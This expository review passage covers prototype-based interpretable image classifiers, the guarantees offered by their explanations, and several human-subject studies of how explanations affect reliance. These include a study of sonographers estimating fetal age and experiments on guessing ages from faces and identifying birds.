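w* is the best set of weights, and H is a table of how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from w*. The qualifying weights form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension per weight. Removing a prototype means keeping only the slice of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. The program can find this slice within seconds, and if there isn't one, it reports that the model needs the prototype.

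In one bird model, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked quite different. The new model was about as accurate but gave a different explanation. The weights in a display may therefore be only one of many sets that work equally well.

To test the method with people, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, each person removed 81 prototypes in 34 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computation. Accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. An earlier correction method, ProtoPDebug, took 94 minutes of computation for the same removals, and its effect on accuracy varied much more from person to person.

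Proto-RSet guarantees that the deleted prototypes have no weight, but the remaining prototypes may still contain the same clue, as they did in the traffic-sign experiment of Gautam and colleagues. A person can also remove only the prototypes whose faults they can see.

The team also tried Proto-RSet on a model that classifies skin lesions. They found that 10 of its 21 prototypes either focused outside the lesion or duplicated others. Removing nine of these raised accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. Proto-RSet gave a warning against removing the tenth, and when the team removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9 per cent. Either the classifier depended on something outside the lesions or the picture did not show well what the prototype represented.

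INSightR-Net would need a new version of this method because it predicts with a weighted mean instead of the linear last layer that Proto-RSet requires. Deleting prototypes from ExPeRT should be easier, since neighbouring prototypes have almost the same label. However, a picture of a whole brain doesn't show whether the match came from the skull, so an expert might not know which prototypes to delete.

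### Which comparisons guarantee the output

The displayed prototypes may not be enough to determine the prediction, even if readers interpret each one correctly. An abductive latent explanation lists enough facts about an image's features that any image for which the same facts hold must get the same output. Soria and colleagues introduced these explanations for prototype classifiers in 2025.

Their penguin example shows how to check the guarantee. The two highest scores are 8 for the royal penguin's beak and 3 for the emperor's neck patch. If the explanation lists only the beak, every other score could be anywhere from 0 to 8. The program tries the combination that most favours the emperor, and the emperor wins by 216 to 120, so the beak alone doesn't guarantee a prediction of royal penguin. If the explanation also lists the neck patch, no unlisted score can exceed 3. The royal penguin then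 wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so these two comparisons are enough.

The second comparison is evidence against the predicted species. The guarantee depends on this comparison, but a display that showed only supporting evidence would omit it.

This check produced the long lists described earlier. A second method also uses the distances between prototypes. If two prototypes are 5 units apart and a latent patch is 1 unit from the first, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from the second. One listed distance therefore limits the range of many distances that are not listed.

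An explanation of this second kind is a list of distances, each between one latent patch and one prototype. It needed an average of 671 of the 98,000 possible distances for correctly classified birds, which is too many for a person to read, and all 98,000 for wrongly classified birds.

In 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the approach to classifiers that measure similarity in other ways. The table shows how many prototypes the first method had to list for bird photographs. In the Gaussian version of ProtoPNet, each prototype has a learned spread as well as a position.

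| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

TesNet was the most accurate and needed less than a fifth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, so shorter explanations don't require a less accurate model. However, the ranking depends on the images. For pet breeds, PIP-Net needed 131 prototypes and ProtoPNet needed 99. A method designed for PIP-Net's weights, which are mostly zero, cut PIP-Net's list to 30 prototypes.

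Showing three or four prototypes will therefore rarely guarantee a classifier's output. In regression, even a tiny change in the weight of a hidden prototype can alter the predicted number, so a useful guarantee has to allow some margin. INSightR-Net would need to show about 15 prototypes on average to confine the prediction to a range of roughly one grade, based on the limits worked out earlier for hidden prototypes.

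ExPeRT could set much tighter limits on the influence of hidden prototypes. In the ideal case, where the three nearest fetal prototypes have 95 per cent of the weight, the hidden 5 per cent could move the prediction within a range of only 0.85 weeks, or six days, because the labels span about 17 weeks. A program could tighten the limits further by using the distances between prototypes to rule out hidden ones that must lie outside the radius. Real distances are less exact, so a program would have to calculate the range for each scan. It could then print the range beside the examples, with a note that it measures the influence of the hidden prototypes and not the likely error in the predicted age.

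## The controlled study with sonographers

The tests described so far can't establish whether a prototype explanation helps clinicians. An explanation could fail all of them and still help, for instance by drawing attention to a useful part of the scan, or pass them all without helping anyone. The only way to find out is to show explanations to clinicians and measure what they do. Nicolson and colleagues did this in 2025 with their binned fetal-age model. They expected the explanations to raise clinicians' trust in the model, leading them to rely on it more and estimate ages more accurately.

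The study measures trust and reliance separately, because a person can distrust a model and still follow it. The team used questionnaires to measure trust, which is an attitude, and measured reliance, which is a behaviour, by how far clinicians changed their estimates after seeing the model's.

### Three rounds with the same scans

Ten clinicians took part: nine sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans for a living, and one doctor training in obstetrics. Seven of the ten had at least six years' experience of fetal ultrasound, and seven scanned pregnant women every day. Working online, each of them estimated the age of the fetus in the same 65 head scans three times:

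- In stage 1, they saw only the scan. They gave an estimate, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, marked the regions they had found useful and ticked the features they had used, such as the shape of the skull.
- In stage 2, at least 24 hours later, they also saw the model's prediction, a range such as 18–20 weeks.
- In stage 3, after at least another 24 hours, they saw the same prediction with an explanation made of four prototypes.

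The scans covered 13 to 42 weeks of pregnancy fairly evenly. To choose them, the team looked through 260 scans, 20 from each of the model's bins, and rejected any that cut off part of the head or showed it too small.

The explanation showed each prototype in its own row, with the largest contributor at the top. On the screen from a small 2022 pilot by Nicolson and colleagues, each row has four pictures: the training image and the new scan, each shown once with a heatmap and once with a box. Four such rows make sixteen pictures per scan.

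The team used written instructions and a demonstration video to explain the display with the phrase "this looks like that", meaning that the highlighted regions of the training images look like those of the new scan, and therefore the fetus is in the predicted age range. The team did not say how clinicians should use this explanation to revise their estimates, because they wanted to see what people would do by themselves.

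Sonographers normally estimate fetal age by measuring parts of the fetus, such as the circumference of the head, and looking up the result on a growth chart. In this study they had to estimate it by eye. Nicolson (2024) gives two reasons for leaving out measurements in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*. The scans were screenshots taken at whatever zoom the sonographer had chosen, so the number of millimetres per pixel was unknown. The team also wanted to test AI as an aid in settings where no one takes measurements. Clinicians are not trained to estimate age by eye, so the participants were the best-qualified people available but not experts. Even with measurements, according to Nicolson, estimates in the last third of pregnancy can be wrong by three weeks.

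### Measuring reliance on a number

The study's main measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which psychologists developed in research on how people use other people's opinions:

weight of advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a clinician first estimates 200 days, the model predicts 220, and the clinician then revises the estimate to 214. The weight of advice is (200 − 214) / (200 − 220) = 0.7, because the clinician moved 14 of the 20 days towards the model's prediction. A clinician who keeps the first estimate scores 0, and one who adopts the model's prediction scores 1. The score is negative if the clinician moves away from the prediction and above 1 if the clinician moves past it. Both later stages use the stage 1 estimate as the first estimate.

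The formula gives misleading scores when the first estimate is already close to the model's. If the clinician had started at 219 days and moved to 214, the score would be −5, which looks like a strong rejection even though all three estimates lie within a week of each other. The team therefore excluded cases where the first estimate and the model's differed by less than a week.

A high weight of advice is only good if the advice is good. Earlier studies judged this by asking whether people followed a model when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong. A predicted age is almost never exactly right, and any cut-off for "right enough" would be arbitrary. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the model's error with the error of the clinician's own first estimate:

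| | Model closer to the true age | Model not closer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician moved towards the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Clinician did not | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

If the true age in the example is 216 days, the clinician's first estimate was off by 16 days and the model's by 4, so moving to 214 was appropriate reliance. If the true age is 205 days, the clinician was off by 5 days and the model by 15, so the same move was over-reliance.

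This rule suits regression well, but it can count a change that improves the estimate as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 208 days, so that the clinician's first estimate was off by 8 days and the model's by 12. Moving to 214 reduces the clinician's error to 6 days, but still counts as over-reliance. This can happen whenever the two estimates lie on opposite sides of the truth, which is when compromising between them works best. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that the rule measures whether relying on the model was justified, not whether the estimate improved.

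The published rule for appropriate reliance can also count small differences as failures. If a clinician estimates 219 days and keeps that estimate after the model predicts 220, and the true value is 221, the rule counts this as under-reliance, even though the model was only one day closer. The weight of advice excludes cases where the clinician's first estimate and the model's prediction are this close.

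### Errors and reliance

The table gives the averages for the ten clinicians. Agreement is the share of estimates that fell inside the model's range. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the stages had the same effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| | Stage 1: no AI | Stage 2: predictions | Stage 3: with explanations | p, stage 1 to 2 | p, stage 2 to 3 |
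|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 0.008 | 0.6 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.002 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 | – | 0.58 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% | – | 0.3 |

Seeing the model's predictions cut clinicians' average error by a third and doubled how often they agreed with the model. Adding the explanations improved every measure slightly, but none of these improvements was significant.

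The model alone had an error of 9.4 days on the same scans, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. Nicolson and colleagues were surprised that people with no training in the task did not defer to the model more. In their breakdown, clinicians under-relied on the model on 22 per cent of the scans in stage 2 and over-relied on it on 12 per cent. In stage 3, the figures were 20 and 10 per cent.

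Copying the model would not have been ideal either, because a few of its errors were very large. The errors had a standard deviation of 14.4 days, which was larger than their average and means that most were small. Explanations would be most valuable if they helped clinicians spot the few large errors. The best evidence that they did would be a rise in appropriate reliance. It rose by 3.4 percentage points, or about two scans out of 65 for each clinician.

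The 69 per cent figure is also hard to judge without a baseline. A sonographer who always moved towards the model's estimate would be scored as appropriate on every scan where the model was closer. Given the errors of 9.4 and 23.5 days, the model was probably closer on a large majority of scans, so always moving towards it might well have scored above 69 per cent.

For the same reason, a lower error in stage 3 would not prove that the clinicians had understood the explanations. The model was much more accurate than they were, so anything that persuaded them to follow it more, including a convincing but meaningless picture, would probably have reduced their errors.

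### Trust, confidence and time

The explanations did not raise trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 after stage 2 to 3.00 after stage 3, while agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10. Neither change was significant (p = 0.45 and 0.084). Nicolson's thesis described the same answers as a reduction in trust, alongside a small increase in reliance. The 2025 article says only that any signal points towards a decrease in trust.

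The averages hide two groups that moved in opposite directions. Four clinicians found the explanations helpful and six did not, and the supplement to the study by Nicolson and colleagues gives each group's average answers:

| Statement | Not helpful (6 people), stage 2 → 3 | Helpful (4 people), stage 2 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| I felt the algorithm's estimates were accurate | 4.17 → 2.83 | 3.25 → 3.50 |
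| The algorithm's estimate was helpful in my decision making | 4.17 → 3.00 | 3.50 → 3.75 |
| I trust the algorithm | 3.50 → 2.83 | 3.00 → 3.25 |
| I distrust the algorithm | 2.17 → 3.33 | 3.00 → 2.75 |

The first row is the most striking. The model's estimates were identical in the two stages, but six clinicians who had thought them accurate changed their minds after seeing how the model arrived at them. An explanation that makes no sense to its reader may therefore reduce the credibility a model has gained from its predictions.

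This evidence is weak, however, because the groups are tiny and the split depends on answers from stage 3. Anyone who was tired or annoyed that day would have rated everything on the form lower, including the explanations.

Clinicians also agreed less with a statement that they were comfortable using machine learning to estimate fetal age in their own practice, with the average falling from 4.30 to 3.50 (p = 0.046). The article describes these as scores from the beginning and end of the study, but the supplement labels the 4.30 average as coming from after stage 2. If the supplement is right, the whole fall happened when the explanations appeared. Oddly, the fall was larger among those who found the explanations helpful (4.50 to 3.00) than among the others (4.17 to 3.83).

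The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, from 3.18 to 3.33 with the predictions and to 3.39 with the explanations. The second increase is equivalent to each clinician giving a score one point higher on four of the 65 scans. Both increases were statistically significant, with p-values far below 0.001 and of 0.014, but these values are misleading because the team must have treated the 650 individual ratings as independent, although ratings by the same person tend to rise and fall together. With one pair per clinician, ten in all, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test they used cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.002.

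In stage 3, clinicians who found the explanations helpful gave more scores of 2 and 4 and fewer scores of 3. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this group used the explanations to decide when to be confident. To confirm this, they would need to show that the estimates rated 4 were more accurate than those rated 2.

The explanations added little time. Clinicians took an average of 17.2 seconds per scan in stage 2 and 19.6 seconds in stage 3, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.66). Such a small increase is practical for a busy clinic, but it also suggests that the clinicians didn't study the explanations closely, since an extra 2.4 seconds is only 0.6 seconds per prototype. They may have spent somewhat longer on the explanations if seeing the scans for a third time made the rest of the task faster.

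### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

From stage 2 to stage 3, the clinicians' average errors changed by −7.1, −7.1, −5.9, −2.8, −1.1, −0.2, +0.4, +1.2, +4.4 and +4.6 days. Six clinicians improved and four got worse. Nicolson and colleagues regard this variation as a central finding, because almost none of the ten changes were close to the average reduction of 1.4 days.

Agreement with the model varied just as much. One clinician's agreement rose from 49 to 98 per cent when the explanations appeared, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another clinician's error fell by the same amount, but their agreement rose only from 29 to 37 per cent. Two clinicians stayed inside the model's range on every scan in both stages, so the explanations could change their estimates very little.

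A fifth clinician's agreement dropped from 97 to 69 per cent, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician wrote that they had not revealed the model's predictions because the explanations had made them lose interest in them. Clinicians without AI agreed with the model on only 35 per cent of the scans on average, so this clinician probably looked at some of the predictions or remembered them from stage 2.

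Clinicians who found the explanations more helpful tended to improve more. The correlation between their agreement with "I found the explanations helpful in making my estimates" and the change in their error was −0.74 (p = 0.014), where a fall in error is an improvement. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that clinicians could tell when the explanations were helping them, contrary to earlier research in which doctors' opinions of explanations did not predict the effect of those explanations.

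On a simpler reading, people who liked the explanations may have followed the model more as a result, and following this model reduced errors whether or not they understood the explanations. The clinician whose agreement doubled to 98 per cent and the one who stopped looking at the predictions both fit this account. One exception to the pattern was the clinician whose error rose most, by 4.6 days, and who wrote only that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its conclusion.

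The correlation is also one of many that the team calculated. The supplement lists 47 factors that the team tested against the change in error, including age, experience and questionnaire answers. Even if none of them were related to it, about two would be expected to have p-values below 0.05, and three did. None reached the p-value of about 0.001 that a standard correction for 47 tests would require. In the study's favour, all three were opinions about the explanations themselves, where a link is most plausible. But with ten people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9.

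The small sample also weakens the negative findings. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that nothing known before stage 3 predicted well who would benefit. With ten people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be significant. Years of experience had a correlation of −0.37, meaning more experienced clinicians tended to improve more. This may be chance, but a study of this size could easily have missed a useful predictor.

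### What confused the readers

After stage 3, the team asked the clinicians how the explanations had influenced their decisions. Their answers give more insight into the explanations than the averages do.

One clinician could not understand why some explanations "related to gestations completely different" from the scan. The model can produce such examples while working as designed, because it compares small patches. A patch of skull from a much younger fetus might closely match one in the new scan, and the last layer might then count this match towards the right age range. Readers who are told that "this looks like that" and shown a whole head of the wrong age are naturally confused, because they cannot tell that the model used only a small part of it.

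The most detailed complaint came from a clinician who found that the heatmaps and boxes were often unrelated to the scan. Sometimes the box marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, although the head in the new scan was in a different position. Like ProtoPNet, the model matches image features regardless of where they appear. Sonographers identify structures by their position, so a match between the back of one head and the front of another looks like a mistake to them.

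The same clinician noticed boxes on parts of the skull where ultrasound produces so many false echoes that a person cannot analyse them, and added that "maybe the algorithm can". The display could not show whether the model had found real information there, matched the false echoes, or matched something else and the box was in the wrong place.

Others responded to the confusion by relying on their own judgement. One wrote that they had done so because the explanations "did not make clear sense". On these scans, that was usually the worse option, and this clinician's error rose by 1.2 days.

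The positive comments were mostly about where to look. One clinician said that seeing the area the model used had improved their trust and understanding. Another said the algorithm had shown them where to look, although it was sometimes "completely off". Both clinicians improved by 7.1 days. Neither mentioned the resemblance to earlier cases, which is supposed to be the advantage of prototypes over saliency maps. If only the marked region helped, a heatmap alone might have worked as well, but the study did not test heatmaps without prototypes.

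A third clinician, whose estimates improved by 5.9 days, would have preferred to scan the patient in person and measure the width of the cerebellum. A fourth saw no need for explanations and would use the algorithm with confidence if it were proven accurate.

Part of the difficulty may be that clinicians reasoned differently from one another even without AI. In stage 1, they ticked an average of 2.8 features per scan, and each used about eight different features over the whole set. The list of features included the amount of fluid around the fetus, shadows, how hard the view seemed to have been to get, and the size of the fetus relative to the width of the ultrasound beam. Few of these would be recognisable in a small patch of the head.

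### Practice, chance and the order of the stages

All ten clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of the explanations is mixed up with the effect of repeating the task. By stage 3, they had already seen every scan twice, the second time with the model's prediction. Those predictions were off by only 9.4 days on average, so the clinicians may have learned in stage 2 what fetal heads look like at different ages. Some may also have remembered particular answers. Boredom could have made their estimates worse, and at least one clinician reported losing interest.

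Practice could also explain part of the improvement from stage 1 to stage 2, but is unlikely to explain most of it. The share of clinicians' estimates that fell within the model's ranges rose from 35 to 70 per cent once clinicians could see those ranges. The 1.4-day improvement in stage 3 is small enough that practice could explain all of it.

A better design would give half of the clinicians the explanations in stage 2 and the other half in stage 3. Alternatively, a control group could repeat stage 2 without explanations. The control group would also show how much each clinician's results vary between attempts, which the study cannot separate from the effect of the explanations. Some clinicians would have improved and others got worse just by repeating the task, so the range from −7.1 to +4.6 days overstates how differently the explanations affected them.

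The published standard deviations point the same way. The clinicians' average errors had a standard deviation of 6.6 days in stage 2 and 4.2 in stage 3, and the ten changes have one of 4.3. These figures fit together only if

4.2² = 6.6² + 4.3² + 2r × 6.6 × 4.3

where r is the correlation between a clinician's error in stage 2 and the change that followed. Solving this gives r = −0.78, so the clinicians with the largest errors in stage 2 tended to improve most, and those with the smallest errors tended to get worse. Some of this is what happens whenever people repeat a task, because unusually good and bad results are partly luck. Clinicians who had ignored the model in stage 2 also had the most to gain from starting to follow it.

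The team compared errors between the stages using independent t-tests, which treat the ten results from stage 2 and the ten from stage 3 as if they came from twenty different people. A paired test uses each person's change instead, which removes the lasting differences between good and bad estimators. The ten published changes average an improvement of 1.4 days, and a paired test on them gives a p-value of about 0.35, compared with 0.6 for the independent test. The result is still not significant, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a deterioration of 1.7 days.

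That interval best summarizes the study's finding on accuracy. It includes no effect, but also a benefit more than half as large as the 7.8-day improvement clinicians got from the predictions. A non-significant result in such a small study is not evidence that the explanations were useless.

If explanations truly reduced errors by 1.4 days, and people varied as much as they did here, a study with ten clinicians would have only about a 15 per cent chance of finding a significant effect. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take around 80 clinicians. In the 2022 pilot, the team planned to recruit 30 sonographers, which would have given a chance of a little under 40 per cent.

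The pilot had one clinician and 64 scans. The clinician's error fell from 23.3 to 9.2 days with the predictions and by a further 0.8 days with the explanations. The pilot used the model before pruning, so the four prototypes accounted for much less of the output than in the main study. The clinician's starting error was almost the same as the average in the main study, but the predictions reduced it by nearly twice as much as they did for the ten participants there. One participant who is unusually willing to follow AI advice can make it look much more effective than it is for most people.

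Other researchers cannot rerun the analysis with better tests, because the participants' consent forms do not allow the team to share the data. The results also apply to only one model and one way of displaying its reasoning. Reactions might differ among clinicians who see a precise age computed from three or four labelled whole-brain images, or among experts working on a task they know well.

### How the team explains the results

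Nicolson and colleagues think the explanations did not raise trust because they did not match the way clinicians judge age. Sonographers use measurements and anatomical landmarks, whereas the display relied on them accepting that two patches looked alike. None of the ten had used heatmaps to analyse images before. Working out what the pictures meant may have distracted them from the scan, but the study did not measure mental effort. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a systematic review of clinicians' trust that is consistent with these ideas. The review found that explanations can leave trust unchanged or lower it when they are confusing, demanding or poorly matched to the task.

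Given such varied reactions, Nicolson and colleagues prefer to look first for a format that most clinicians understand in the same way, rather than tailor explanations to each clinician. They suggest linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines, designing screens that leave less room for interpretation, and training people to use them. Future studies could tell clinicians beforehand how accurate the model is, or make them engage with an explanation before they accept the model's answer. Studies lasting months would show whether people learn to use the explanations or stop looking at them.

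The team also sees a gap in regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. This assumes that such tools help. Since four of the ten clinicians did worse after receiving explanations, Nicolson and colleagues argue that regulators may need to test how explanations affect users, as well as how accurate the model is.

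In the thesis, Nicolson goes further and questions whether medicine needs explanations. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they work. By that standard, explanations should be tested against other ways of helping clinicians, such as showing how uncertain the model is about each scan. This model would suit such a comparison because a few very large errors account for much of its average error. A reliable warning on those scans might help more than showing four prototypes on every scan.

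## Other experiments with people

The study of ten sonographers was too small to settle whether explanations help people estimate a number. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) had already tested a similar question with 1,058 people online, who guessed ages from photographs of faces. The explanations were saliency maps, so the results are only indirect evidence about prototypes. The design is stronger than that of the sonographer study because participants were randomly assigned to conditions. Each condition had about 83 people, and each person made ten guesses.

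### Guessing ages from faces

The model was an ordinary network with an MAE of 5.24 years on its usual test set. Chu and colleagues sampled photographs evenly from all ages, which made the task harder because errors grow with age. They also balanced the set so that the model had been more accurate than earlier human guesses on half the photographs. The model's MAE on this set was 8.5 years.

Every prediction shown to participants came from this same model, but the maps varied. One group saw the model's own saliency maps. A second saw maps from a faulty network trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the age. A third saw random blotches near the edge of the picture. For other groups, the team changed only how it presented the prediction.

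| What participants saw | MAE (years) |
|---|---|
| Face only | 10.0 |
| Face and prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the model's own saliency map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and a map from the faulty network | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from "Pat the AI", with a cartoon robot | 8.0 |
| Prediction as a range, such as 28–32 | 8.0 |

The model's predictions made people more accurate, but the saliency maps did not significantly change their accuracy. Giving the model a name and a face worked as well as showing a real saliency map. The published confidence intervals suggest that adding the real map could have improved accuracy by up to roughly 1.2 years or worsened it by up to roughly 0.4 years. The map could therefore still be useful, but it probably helps less than the predictions, which improved accuracy by 1.6 years.

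Chu and colleagues also measured how far each guess was from the model's prediction. They call this trust, but it is closer to reliance. None of the maps, including the random ones, changed it significantly. The uncertainty is again wide, since the random maps could have moved guesses up to 1.48 years further from the predictions.

Participants rated how easy to understand and reasonable the explanations seemed, giving the real maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random maps 4.71. Some noticed that the blotches missed the face. One wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This is a sensible way to use a model, but it means a bad explanation did not work as a warning.

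One group saw no predictions but was reminded at every photograph that the areas around the eyes and lines anywhere on the face mattered most. The team had identified these regions by going through 200 saliency maps by hand. The group's error fell by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for predictions in the same analysis. Saliency maps for individual photographs, also shown without predictions, had only small effects that could be chance. In this task, a general rule about where to look seems to have been more useful than a separate map for each face.

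### Moving part of the way towards a number

A person who estimates an age can compromise with the model, whereas someone who names a bird has to pick one species. If w is the weight of advice, the error of the final estimate is

final error = (1 − w) × own error + w × model's error

The participant's and model's errors can cancel if they have opposite signs. If a participant guesses 6 years too high and the model 4 years too low, giving the model a weight of 0.6 makes the combined error 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.

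How much it helps to combine people's estimates with a model's depends on how far the two make the same mistakes. People had an MAE of 10.0 years and the model 8.5. If both sets of errors average zero and have distributions of the same shape, the best fixed weighting would give an MAE of 6.5 years for uncorrelated errors, 7.9 for a correlation of 0.5, and 8.5 for a correlation of 0.8, which is no better than the model alone. Some correlation is likely, because a 50-year-old who looks 40 will mislead both. The participants' results of 8.0 to 8.7 years may therefore be close to the best that a fixed weighting can achieve.

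People who know roughly how accurate a model is can give its predictions a fixed weight without an explanation. An explanation adds something only if it shows them which images to follow the model on more, and which less. The participants in Chu and colleagues' experiment had trouble judging when to follow the model. Its predictions helped when a person's own guess was poor, but could hurt when the person was accurate and the model wasn't.

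*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a newer experiment on such adjustments, in which participants saw no explanations. They looked at 160 faces, gave the probability that each person was over 21, and revised it after seeing an AI's verdict. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 20 percentage points higher gave its verdict about 0.07 more weight, and those who were 20 points more confident in their own judgement gave it about 0.06 less. These are correlations, but they suggest that what people already believe about the model and themselves would influence how much they rely on it, alongside any explanation.

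The choice of formula also matters when the answer is a number. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of percentage estimates in pathology, uses an alternative to the weight of advice:

alignment = |revised − first| / (|revised − model's| + |revised − first|)

For a clinician who moves from 200 to 214 days when the model predicts 220, this gives 14 / (6 + 14) = 0.7, the same as the weight of advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so it avoids the extreme scores that led Nicolson and colleagues to exclude some cases. But it ignores direction, so a clinician who starts at 219 days and moves away from the prediction to 214 scores 5 / (6 + 5) = 0.45, as if they had moved almost halfway towards it.

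### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Experiments with prototypes have mostly used classification, where a prediction is either right or wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest set, 19 studies with 50 online participants each. The studies tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on bird photographs, along with Grad-CAM and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions and shows it as a heatmap.

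In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four different predictions about the same photograph and picked the prediction they thought was right. The team hid the species names so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds.

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right one picked from four |
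|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers photographs that the model classified correctly. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Participants believed most predictions, including more than half of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for what one has just been told.

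The methods rank differently on the two tasks, so an experiment with only one task could favor either ProtoPNet or Grad-CAM, depending on the task. With ProtoPNet, participants believed right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, the widest gap of the four methods. With Grad-CAM, the gap was 5 points, but Grad-CAM did best when participants could compare four explanations side by side. Reading effort may be part of the reason, since four Grad-CAM explanations are four heatmaps, while four ProtoPNet explanations can contain 40 matches.

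The results also apply only to simplified versions of the prototype explanations. Participants didn't see ProtoPNet's similarity scores or weights, and for ProtoTree they made only the last two of up to ten decisions. The full versions would probably have been harder to use.

### Whether people see the same similarity

Kim and colleagues also asked participants how similar each matched pair of patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had practically no correlation with the model's scores (0.06).

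The ProtoPNet result is less clear than Kim and colleagues' summary, which reports a gap between human and model judgements. The rank correlations were −0.25 (p = 0.49) in the distinction task and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the agreement task. They treat a negative value as agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the model's best match. The p-values are consistent with only ten data points, perhaps one for each of a species' ten prototypes. With so few, even a correlation of −0.52, which would be moderate agreement, is not significant, so the test does not establish whether human and model judgements agree.

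Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several of HIVE's choices. They argue that people use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently, and that ProtoPNet's rectangles can include areas the prototype does not respond to. HIVE also hid the scores and separated the prototypes by species, so the process it presented differed from the one the model follows. They add that HIVE tested only two prototype models, both on the same set of images.

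Their own experiments used simpler questions and covered six prototype classifiers, trained on birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives. Online workers first had to pass a qualification test. They then saw pictures with an outline around the most active area, instead of a rectangle, and answered three kinds of question:

- Does the outlined part of the prototype show something relevant to the subject?
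- Do the outlined parts of the prototype and the new image show the same thing?
- Given the ten best matches, with their scores and code numbers for the classes, which class did the model choose?

| Model | Clear prototype | Similar match | Model's choice guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
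| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The second column is the most relevant to the phrase "this looks like that". Even with the best model, people accepted fewer than half of the matches, although Davoodi and colleagues had chosen the prototypes that mattered most to each prediction. Their question was simpler than HIVE's and their pictures were better, so HIVE's rating scale and rectangles probably don't fully explain its weak results on similarity.

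The high scores in the third column show that people can follow the last step of the calculation, as they can with a weighted mean of ages, but not that they understand the matches. Davoodi and colleagues told participants that the AI chooses according to how similar and how frequent the prototypes are, and they labelled each prototype with the number of its class. A participant could therefore count the class numbers and add up the prototypes' scores without looking at a single bird. The test also included only images for which the ten best prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's choice, which was true of just 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions.

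Davoodi and colleagues suggest a reason for the poor matches. A version of TesNet with only seven prototypes, one per class, reached about 88 per cent accuracy even though its matches looked very dissimilar. A classifier only needs an image to be closer to the right prototype than to the others. A model that averages labels depends more on the exact distances, but these only have to reflect differences in age, so it could still match two scans that look different to a sonographer.

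### Examples compared with feature maps

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested whether examples change people's reliance on an AI differently from maps of important pixels. They asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, and provided reference pictures of the species so that beginners could do the task. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12 photographs, about as often as the participants, so copying it was not a good strategy.

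The examples were the two training photographs whose features were closest to those of the new photograph, shown without labels. A separate program found them after training, so they are not prototypes, though to a reader the two look similar. The feature maps were saliency maps. One group saw both, with the maps drawn on the examples.

| Explanation | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Final accuracy |
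|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Feature maps | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

The first column covers cases where the participant began with a wrong answer and the AI was right. The second covers cases where the participant was right and the AI was wrong. People who saw examples, with or without maps, followed good advice more often than people who saw only maps. They also followed bad advice more often than people who saw no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, and none of the explanations led to higher final accuracy than the AI's suggestion alone. Examples appear to have made people follow the AI more often without making them better at deciding when to follow it.

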